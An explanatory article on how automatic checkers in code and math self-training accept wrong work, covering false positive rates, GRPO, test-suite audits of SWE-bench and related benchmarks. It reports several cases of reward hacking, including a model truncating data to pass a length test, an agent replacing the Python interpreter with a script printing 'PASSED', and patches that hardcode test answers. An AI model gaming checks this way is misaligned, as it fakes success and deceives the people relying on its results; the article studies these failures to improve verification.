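# Checkers that accept wrong work in code and math self-training: model-written tests, answer matching and proof assistants

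## How does a model train on its own work, and what does the checker decide?

Self-training improves a language model by training it on text it wrote itself. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and training adjusts those probabilities. Good worked solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive, but in mathematics and programming, developers can have the model attempt a problem many times, use an automatic checker to sort the right attempts from the wrong ones, and train on the result. Most papers call the checker a verifier, but the name can mislead because many checkers sometimes accept wrong work.

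In each round of training, developers take a problem from a training set and sample several attempts from the model, which differ because sampling is random. They run a checker that marks each attempt 1 for accepted or 0 for rejected, so nobody has to read them. They then either keep the accepted attempts as training examples or turn every verdict into a score, and adjust the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more probable. The adjusted model writes the attempts for the next round. "Correct" usually has a narrow meaning here. *V-STaR* (2024) defines a math solution as correct if its final answer equals the reference answer, and a program as correct if it passes all the test cases.

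### Rejection fine-tuning

In rejection fine-tuning, developers keep the accepted attempts and train on them as if a person had written them. In an early example, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues showed GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a handful of questions with the reasoning written out, then had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a much larger set. They kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the reference, trained the original model on what they had kept, and repeated the process with the new model until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the final model got 68.8% correct, against 60.0% for GPT-J trained on the right answers without reasoning.

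The filter relies on a stated assumption that reasoning that ends in a right answer is better than reasoning that does not. But on a question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five.

Later versions mostly changed how many attempts the loop draws and how often it repeats. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) drew many solutions per problem and added the correct ones to the human-written set, so the model saw several ways to reach the same answer. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated sampling, filtering and training for a few rounds on competition math and programming problems, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The resulting models did better than models trained on human solutions alone, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. They relate this repeated process to expert iteration,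 a 2017 method that alternates between searching for better solutions and training the model on them. They also left out the STaR step that gives the model the right answer to any question it failed and asks for reasoning that leads there. In their preliminary experiments, this hint produced many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

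Rejection fine-tuning discards rejected attempts, but reinforcement learning also uses them, making some attempts more probable and others less. In the older form of reinforcement learning for language models, a second model trained on human preferences supplied the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

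A common algorithm for it is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because on an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it. GRPO therefore compares attempts at the same problem. It samples a group of them (64 in the original work), and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

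Training then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

In a group of eight attempts, if the checker accepts four, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If it accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The rarer an acceptance is within its group, the more strongly GRPO reinforces it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including work it accepts by mistake.

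### Three checkers and the errors they make

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives three example tests for a sorting function: [1, 2, 3] must come back unchanged, the empty list must come back empty, and [3, 2, 2, 1] must become [1, 2, 2, 3]. A program that reverses any list whose first element is larger than its last, and returns all other lists unchanged, passes all three tests but does not sort correctly, since it turns [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2].

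Answer matching compares the final answer of a math solution with a reference. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer is 45 and answer matching keeps a solution that arrives at 45 despite a step that makes 9 × 5 equal to 50. Answer matching can also reject correct answers. A crude matcher that compares characters will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

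A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, with a small core program that checks every step. Program verifiers do similar work for code. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. One of their examples is a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list. Its specification, the formal statement of what the program must achieve, has two clauses: no element of the list exceeds the result, and the result occurs in the list. Verus accepts a program only after proving that both clauses hold for every permitted list. It can still reject a correct program, typically because the author left out notes on what stays true after each pass through a loop, which Verus may need to find the proof.

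These examples contain both kinds of error. A false positive is wrong work that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A false negative is correct work that the checker rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive", which fits because a false positive looks like any other success in the training log.

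A checker is sound if it accepts only work that meets the specification, so its false positive rate is 0. It is complete if it accepts all such work, so its true positive rate is 1. Wilf and colleagues cite H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no general-purpose program checker can be both sound and complete. Verus is incomplete, so it rejects some correct programs. A test suite is usually unsound, because some wrong program will pass all its tests.

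Whether a checker has accepted wrong work depends on what developers count as wrong. The solution with 9 × 5 = 50 is a false positive if they want valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi note, but not if they care only about the final number.

In rejection fine-tuning, a false negative only withholds an example, whereas in GRPO it marks down a correct attempt. Wilf and colleagues therefore chose rejection fine-tuning for their checker, which is sound but incomplete. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on programming problems. When they hid three quarters of the correct programs from rejection fine-tuning but kept the number of training examples fixed, the model's later success rate fell by only 0.03 percentage points. When they made the checker reject a quarter of the correct attempts under GRPO, the model's own attempts then scored 0.608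 on the unaltered checker, compared with 0.696 without injected errors.

### How much of the kept work is wrong

FPR describes the checker. What the model trains on is the accepted pile, and the share of wrong work in that pile depends on the model and the problem as well. Suppose a share a of the attempts at some problem is correct. The checker accepts a × TPR of all attempts rightly and (1 − a) × FPR wrongly, so

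wrong share of kept data = (1 − a) FPR / (a TPR + (1 − a) FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive it with the TPR set to 1. Here it is for a checker that looks respectable, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, applied to 1,000 attempts:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of kept data |
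|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | about 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 80 | about 30% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | about 84% |

The checker is the same in all three rows, with a Youden's index J (the TPR minus the FPR, a common one-number grade for checkers) of 0.85. The rows differ in how much of the model's work is correct. Accepted wrong work is a minor issue on problems the model usually solves, but it makes up most of the accepted work on problems the model almost never solves. The same checker therefore does the most harm on the hardest problems, which are also the ones from which developers most want the model to learn something new. GRPO makes this worse because it gives the largest push to a lone acceptance in a group, and on a problem from the bottom row that acceptance is wrong 84% of the time.

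Getting the bottom row back to 10% wrong would take an FPR of about 0.2%, nearly fifty times lower. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated discovery, gives the general rule that as new valid work becomes rarer, the FPR has to fall in proportion to keep the wrong share steady. A sound checker has an FPR of zero, so the wrong share is zero however hard the problem. The TPR matters more here than in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who could hide most of the correct programs without harm because no wrong ones took their place. When a checker accepts some wrong work, halving the TPR raises the wrong share as much as doubling the FPR.

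Sampling more solutions and capping the number kept per problem can both worsen the mix of correct and wrong solutions. If the model cannot solve a problem at all and the checker's false positive rate is 10%, sixteen independent attempts produce at least one accepted solution 81% of the time. Sampling more therefore adds problems whose accepted solutions are all wrong. Many loops also cap the number of solutions kept per problem for variety, which gives hard problems as much weight as easy ones. If the problems are split evenly among the three rows of the table, 25% of the training solutions are wrong when the loop keeps everything accepted, and 41% are wrong when it keeps one accepted solution per problem.

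Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on math problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one solution the checker accepted and one it rejected, then gave a random selection of accepted solutions to human experts. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, the quantity in the table above. Two language models that judged the same solutions rated only 24% and 13% of the hardest group wrong.

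As the formula predicts, accepted solutions were wrong more often in the hard group than in the easy group, but the difference was smaller than a fixed FPR would give. If every correct solution passed, the easy group's results imply an FPR of about 22%. At that rate, practically all the accepted solutions in the hard group, where roughly one attempt in six passed, would have been wrong, but the experts found that about half were. The FPR evidently varies from problem to problem. Rao and colleagues say they treat it as constant for simplicity, and note that a multiple-choice question is easier to pass by luck than an open one.

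### From wrong data to wrong lessons

The formula counts wrong examples but doesn't measure their effect on the model. One experiment suggests that the effect may be small. Zhou and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 100%, 50% or 25% of the programs were correct, and found gains on new problems of 7.39, 3.59 and 1.89 percentage points. The gains were roughly proportional to the share of correct programs, as if the wrong ones neither helped nor hurt.

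But those wrong programs were a mix of whatever the model had got wrong on the same problems, whereas a real checker's false positives share the feature that got them accepted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) emphasises that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, and cites an audit in which 25 to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Such errors are systematic because they depend on the attempt itself, unlike random flips of the verdict, so the loop can reward the same mistake repeatedly.

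Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They show that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect the wrong work that the checker accepts. A rising score can therefore mean that the model is getting better at the problems or only at passing the checker.

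## How often do test suites accept wrong programs, and can they be tightened?

A test suite accepts a wrong program whenever none of its inputs brings out the mistake. Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year, and the suite has three tests: 2024 must give True, 2023 must give False, and 2000 must give True. This program passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
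```

Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the program is wrong for years such as 1900 and 2100, which make up three years in every 400.

Adding test inputs helps only slowly unless they are chosen with care. A year drawn at random exposes the mistake with probability 3/400, so a suite of 105 random years would still miss it about 45% of the time. Testing 1900, an edge case, exposes it every time. If the test writer only thinks of years between 1950 and 2050, the program passes any number of tests, because it handles all of those years correctly.

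A test can also run the faulty code but check too little of the result, which programmers call a weak assertion. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache but tests only what the cache does when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose tests checked only that some compressed data was shorter than a baseline. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cutting bytes off the end until the data was short enough, after which it could no longer be decompressed.

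Some false positives bypass the tests altogether. In the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, the grader ran in the sandbox where the coding agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without changing the source code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". Their revised version copies only the agent's code changes into a clean container and grades them there.

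### Short functions and contest problems

MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has three tests per task, and HumanEval, a similar set, averages 7.7. In 2023, the EvalPlus project extended both, giving MBPP+ about 105 tests per task and HumanEval 80 times as many as before. EvalPlus starts with model-written inputs, mutates them into many more, discards those that violate the task's stated preconditions, and runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass rates fell by 15% as a result.

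DeepMind had already found this problem in its own data for AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests. Its researchers read one accepted solution for each of 50 contest problems and found that 62% were wrong. They then added generated tests, which raised the average from about 12 to about 200 per problem, and dropped problems whose tests were still inadequate. When they read a second set of accepted solutions, they found that 4% were wrong. They called these figures false positive rates, but the figures are shares of accepted work that was wrong, as are those of Rao and colleagues.

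Large test suites can also accept wrong programs. LiveCodeBench takes recent contest problems, uses a language model to help generate many test inputs, and gets the expected outputs from a known correct solution. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed its private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Models write more wrong programs for hard problems, so a larger share of the passing solutions would be wrong even if the tests were equally good at both levels. Hard problems may also have more edge cases for the tests to miss.

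### Bug fixes in real projects

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a real bug report or feature request (an "issue") and the project's code at the time, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests decide whether the patch is accepted. Most of these tests come from the human developer's own fix, called the reference or gold patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to make them distinguish every good patch from every bad one. In one task, the code must convert a database password to text. The tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion.

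Estimates of the share of accepted patches that are wrong range from 8% to about half, depending on the method. The simplest method is to run more of the project's existing tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the PatchDiff study, which did this for 877 accepted patches from three systems and found that 68 (8%) failed. The researchers then ran each patch and the reference on generated inputs and found that 260 (30%) behaved differently somewhere. They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, because an issue seldom specifies what the program should do on every input.

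Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for all 500 tasks and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%). Yao and colleagues had an AI agent audit each accepted patch separately by writing tests for task requirements the patch might violate. Across five benchmarks, the audits rejected 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches (34%).

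The highest figure comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers rejected about a third of the original human patches. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that they would not merge roughly half of the model patches that had passed the tests. Some of their objections were to style and readability, so this is an upper limit on the share that were functionally wrong.

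Where researchers draw the line between "different" and "wrong" probably explains much of the spread. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, shows how much depends on it. For each accepted patch, a language model wrote a script that ran the changed code on a handful of inputs, marking which of them the task description covers. Rajan ran the script on the accepted patch and on the reference, and had models judge whether each difference was a real fault:

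| Source of accepted patches | Patches compared | Differ on an input the task describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| DeepSWE (leaderboard) | 1,344 | 542 (40.3%) | 12 (0.9%) |

Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of accepted patches on DeepSWE. That is close to the share that Rajan found merely to differ, and nearly fifty times the share that Rajan counts as wrong. The two audits looked at different models and runs, and Rajan's last step was strict. Two models had to call a DeepSWE patch wrong independently before it went to a third review, which cleared 20 of the 47 patches that reached it and was unsure about 15. No person labelled any case in the table. The true share of wrong patches among those accepted on DeepSWE is probably between 1% and 40%, and the two audits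 don't narrow it much further.

The training-data rows matter most for self-training because they directly measure how much of the kept data is wrong. Developers kept each patch in the SWE-smith row because it passed its tests, and the patches helped train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. A second model reviewed the same cases, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches judged wrong were wrong, and judged 32 others wrong. The estimated share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict counts. One of the wrong patches recognises the random seeds that the tests use and returns answers from a table. In a third training set, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan judged 9 of 384 accepted patches wrong (2.3%). Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests check only unrelated work that the human developer had included in the same change, so a patch could earn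 the reward without addressing the issue.

### How many tasks accept a deliberate cheat

Most of those patches came from models trying to solve the task. Rajan also measured how many tasks accept a patch written to pass the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three such patches per task. Of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 14 accepted at least one, but on three of those the patch was the correct fix, which leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The audit's first version, from June 2026, counted all 14, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites that version's range of 25 to 28.5%. The 25% came from R2E-Gym, where Rajan now gives 2 to 4 tasks out of 16, because two of the four suspect tasks may have accepted only correct fixes.

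The result depends heavily on which model is the attacker. On the same 49 tasks, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 got a wrong patch accepted 57.8% of the time when shown an excerpt of the reference patch, averaged over three runs, and 32.0% of the time when shown none of it. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue count, the rates with the excerpt are 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. The sample is small and covers two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

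None of these figures is a false positive rate, because a single accepted cheat makes a task "hackable" even if its tests reject every other wrong patch. A model that never looks for the cheat may never submit it. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes, so during training the false positive rate can drift from the rate for ordinary attempts towards the rate for deliberate cheating.

### Tests that reject good code

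The same suites also reject correct programs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original implementation. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were missing from the description.

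OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated 5 to 10%. METR also checked for wrongly rejected patches and found one on only 1 of 27 issues.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and withdrew the recommendation within months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Engineers who reviewed the suspect tasks found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that checked too little, and a parallel review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues wrote and ran new tests for SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected at least one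 previously accepted patch on half of its tasks. The benchmarks and methods differ, but reviewers who only read the tests may also miss weak ones, because an untried input is harder to notice than a test that demands a function name the task never mentions.

### Adding tests and checking them

The obvious way to fix a test suite that accepts wrong programs is to add tests. Wu and colleagues note that if the programs stay the same and each must pass every test, adding tests cannot enlarge the set of accepted programs. Neither the FPR nor the TPR can therefore rise. Whether the suite improves depends on whether the new tests reject wrong programs rather than correct ones.

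Ma and colleagues explain why sheer numbers run out of force. If one test catches a given wrong program with probability p, and the tests were independent, a hundred would catch almost anything. But tests from the same generator tend to succeed and fail together. With an average correlation ρ between them, n tests are worth only

effective tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and the chance of catching the program is roughly 1 − (1 − p) raised to that power. If p and ρ are both 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine independent ones and catch the program 62% of the time. A thousand catch it 65% of the time, and no further number does noticeably better. The leap-year tests drawn from 1950 to 2050 are an extreme case.

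To get past the ceiling, Ma and colleagues gave a language model correct and wrong human submissions and had it write inputs meant to make the correct and wrong programs produce different outputs. On contest problems with known wrong submissions, the resulting suites caught 90.6% of those submissions, an FPR of about 9%, but they caught every known wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems.

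Model-written tests are often wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the cheats it had found, then ran each test on the reference patch, which ought to pass. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One called a function with the same argument twice, which crashes any program. Another checked that a function decoded HTML, when the function is supposed to encode it.

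*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.2% of the tests from an untrained Qwen model failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix, as a good test should. A second agent's success rate fell from 61.2% to 57.3% when it revised its patches using feedback from those tests, but rose to 65.3% with tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6.

In a training loop, a test with a wrong expected answer rejects every correct program, so any program that passes is wrong. If only one program in a GRPO group passes, that wrong program gets the strongest reinforcement in the group. Most of the pipelines described here run each new test on a known-correct solution and discard the test if the solution fails, which takes little compute.

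That filter does not catch tests that match the reference too closely. A developer's patch includes incidental choices, such as the wording of an error message, and a test that checks for them passes on the reference but fails on correct patches that differ in those details. Yu and colleagues told their model to remove such tests, but when they read through the results by hand, they still found some in 53 of the 500 tasks. They rewrote or deleted these tests before reporting the 20% figure. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15%.

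Yao and colleagues use two agents. The first writes tests from the task description and keeps only those that the reference passes, because a test written from the description alone might have a wrong expected value. The second removes any test of behaviour that the description does not ask for, because a test based on the reference alone might reject programs for harmless differences. The second agent must not use the reference to decide what the task requires.

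A stricter benchmark called SWEPatchTest shows that both steps are necessary. It checks whether a model's tests distinguish the buggy code from the reference fix, and whether they correctly sort a pool of other patches into right and wrong. According to Wu and colleagues, the best setup passed the first check on 59.3% of tasks and both checks on 9.2%.

### Why a judge's word is not enough

Developers often ask another language model whether a new test will block a given cheat, because running everything takes time and the environment is awkward to set up. Rajan checked how reliable the answers are. Across four versions of the repair process, a model judge, which voted three times on each test in most runs, judged 92 times that a test blocked a cheat. Running the tests could settle 61 of those verdicts, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference solution, and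 in the other 16 it passed on both the reference solution and the cheat. Filtering out tests that fail on the reference solution removes only the first kind of error, and with the filter in place the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts.

The errors made the repaired suite look much safer than it was. In the run without the filter, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as now safe, but running the tests confirmed only one. To decide whether a test blocks a cheat, the judge has to predict how two versions of a large program will behave, when running them would show this directly.

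The same caution applies to the model that writes the cheats. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, 28 of the 91 supposed cheats it wrote that passed the tests were the correct fix. Anyone who trusted its labels would have counted these good patches as evidence of bad tests. A test run is also valid only if the setup works. One of Rajan's early scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest without warning, and ran the tests anyway.

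### Which problems to drop

Developers drop some problems instead of repairing them, and they use different rules to decide which. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, started from 12,275 contest problems in DeepMind's collection, which come with many human submissions already marked right or wrong. They re-ran the submissions to check the marks, had a model write programs that generate new inputs, and kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on the output. Agreement among many solutions is more reliable than a single reference solution, because people who solved the problem separately are less likely to make the same incidental choice. They then dropped problems that had too few correct solutions or whose tests still accepted too many wrong ones. This left 2,723 problems, or 22%. They accepted the loss to get cleaner labels, but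 a project with fewer problems might not.

That method needs known-correct and known-wrong programs, which bug reports from real projects don't include. Dan and colleagues, who maintain SWE-Bench Pro, instead checked whether the fault lay in the task description or the tests. If the description left out something the tests check, an engineer added it, and a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference then had to solve the task from the new text. If the tests were at fault, the team usually dropped the task, because the engineers did not write new tests. They dropped 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731.

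Their search for thin tests used an AI agent that compared each task's description, tests and reference patch without running anything. A further audit looked only at failed attempts, so it could not find wrong patches that passed. Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark, giving it one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible. It got a wrong patch accepted on 23 tasks. One of these patches was a query rewriter that consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan's pipeline then produced a new test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

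## What happens when one model writes both the code and the tests?

A test catches a bug only if its author has not made the same mistake, which is one reason software teams like someone other than the programmer to write the tests. In self-training, the same model often writes both the code and the tests. Most collections of programming problems include only a few tests per problem, newly invented problems have none, and the model being trained is the easiest source of the missing tests. If that model misreads a task while writing the program, it may well misread it the same way while writing the tests.

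Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, so that [5, 5, 4] gives 4. The model overlooks the word "distinct" and writes three tests: [3, 1, 2] must give 2, [5, 5, 4] must give 5, and [7, 2, 7, 1] must give 7. Only the first is right. It also writes three programs, two of which contain the same misreading:

| Program | [3, 1, 2] → 2 | [5, 5, 4] → 5 | [7, 2, 7, 1] → 7 | Verdict |
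|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates, then takes the second-largest value (correct) | pass | fail (returns 4) | fail (returns 2) | rejected |
| Sorts the list and takes the second value from the top (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | accepted |
| Deletes one copy of the largest value and takes the largest of the rest (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | accepted |

A loop that requires a program to pass every test keeps the two wrong programs and discards the correct one. Under GRPO, each wrong program gets an advantage of about +0.71 and the correct one gets −1.41, so training pushes hardest against the only program that works. Running the tests on a known-correct solution would expose the two bad tests, but a loop that generates its own problems has no such solution.

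If the model misreads the problem the same way when writing the code and the tests, wrong code can pass even when every test is correct. For example, if the model had tested only lists without repeated values, all three programs would have passed.

How often a model gets both the code and the tests wrong depends on whether its mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose a model misreads one task in five. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of a misreading, a program and a test that the model writes separately will both be based on a misreading only 4% of the time. If the model always misreads the same fifth of the tasks, both will be based on a misreading 20% of the time, and drawing more samples won't lower that rate.

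### Tests written after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much worse a model's tests become once it has written a faulty program. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python exercises. Konstantinou and colleagues dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they kept the wrong program that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining bugs were fairly subtle. Models then wrote tests for these programs. A bug counted as caught only if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.

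Models caught about 14% of the bugs when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, and about 25% when they started a fresh conversation with only the task description. The gap ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across the five models. In another comparison, which used fresh conversations, models given both the description and the faulty program did hardly better than models given only the program. Models that see the code seem to infer the task from it and make little use of the description.

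Konstantinou and colleagues tried asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step, and check its own tests afterwards, but the gap remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when given the code and told to check its work, and 4,374 when given only the description, but the smaller set caught more bugs. Both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code.

The problem is probably the tests' expected values. Tests that models wrote from the description alone often triggered the bug less frequently than tests from models that had seen the code, yet caught it more frequently. Many of the models that had seen the code apparently recorded its buggy output as the correct answer.

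In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) call a test "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version of the code and fails on the fixed version. They gave eleven models 318 methods from real Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. The models wrote more misguided tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug when the prompt contained the buggy version. For example, `StringUtils.equals` should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returns false when the types differ, and a model that saw it wrote a test requiring false.

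Buggy code behaves correctly on most inputs, and Zhao and colleagues found that most tests that pass on the buggy version also pass on the fixed one. An earlier study therefore overstated the number of misguided tests, because it counted every test that passes on buggy code.

Their remedy is to have the model briefly describe what the method is meant to do, then write the tests from that description without seeing the code. In the `StringUtils.equals` case, the description captured the intended behaviour even though the model wrote it from the buggy code. Giving the model both the description and the code helped little, because it could still follow the code.

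Hiding the code keeps a faulty program from influencing the tests, but the tests still depend on the model's own tendencies. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that wrote tests without seeing the code still missed three quarters of the bugs. The selected bugs were subtle, so this figure doesn't apply to wrong programs in general.

### More tests from the same author

Ma and colleagues found signs of such habits when they compared wrong programs by models with wrong programs by people. The models' errors fell into tight clusters, while the people's varied widely. Test suites built mainly from model-written material also missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. The team then had three models write 50 complete tests for each contest problem, with both inputs and expected outputs. After the team removed the invalid tests, the suites generally caught fewer than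 60% of the known wrong submissions, and caught all of them on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests far more easily than the contests' official tests.

More tests from the same model do little to catch a mistake that its code and tests share. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding one false sentence to a task description, such as a claim that the lists arrive sorted, while leaving the task's real requirements and hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs and a set of tests from this description, and the system picked the program that did best on those tests. Across eleven combinations of model and benchmark, the share of tasks for which the system picked a correct program fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

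The false sentence changed the tests as well as the programs. List inputs that contradict the sentence are the most likely to expose the mistake, and their share of the suites' list inputs fell by 9.6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12.9 for the 14-billion one and 18.9 for the 32-billion one. A true but irrelevant sentence made little difference. When He and colleagues kept the same programs but removed the false sentence from the test-writing prompt, the system overlooked fewer correct programs.

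On HumanEval+ with the 7-billion-parameter model, the system picked a correct program for 77.0% of tasks, although the pool contained one for 89.9%. Adding more tests from the same source raised the 77.0% figure by 0.97 points, and sampling more programs lowered it slightly. An auditor that probed each program for weaknesses without relying on the false sentence raised it by 4.73 points, about five times as much as the additional tests did. A larger budget for the auditor increased the gain to 5.40 points.

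Real task descriptions seldom contain a planted falsehood, so the experiment shows what a shared mistake does but not how common such mistakes are. The experiment also covered only the choice between finished programs, so it doesn't show whether a training loop would correct or reinforce the mistake.

### Agreement in place of ground truth

Systems in which one model writes both the code and the tests differ mainly in how much ground truth they keep. Ground truth here means outside information about what is right, such as a reference solution or tests that come with a problem.

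CodeT (2022) has a model write many programs and many tests for the same problem, runs every program on every test, and picks a program that passes many tests and behaves like many of the other programs. It does no training, so neither the coder nor the tester has a reward. The method relies on correct programs behaving alike and wrong ones failing in different ways. In the second-largest example, the wrong programs agree with each other, so CodeT would pick one of them.

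Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when counting passed tests favours correct programs. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right. A correct program passes all of those and, in their model, none of the others, so it passes a share p. A wrong program passes a right test with probability a and a wrong test with probability b. The correct program's average lead is

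margin = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If the margin is positive, enough tests will put the correct program ahead. If it is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more certain to win. With p = 30%, a = 42% and b = 15%, the margin is about +0.07. A shared misreading raises b, the rate at which wrong programs pass wrong tests, and if b rises to 30%, the margin falls to −0.04. In the table above, a and b are both 1 and p is one third, so the margin is −0.67.

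Even a positive margin may be too small to help much. The paper's lower bound on the chance of ranking the two programs correctly is roughly 1 − e^(−margin² × tests / 8). At a margin of 0.5, the bound reaches 90% after about 74 tests, but at 0.07 it takes nearly 4,000. The derivation also assumes that the tests are independent draws, but tests from one model are not. A margin that is positive on average can still be negative on the problems that the model always misreads.

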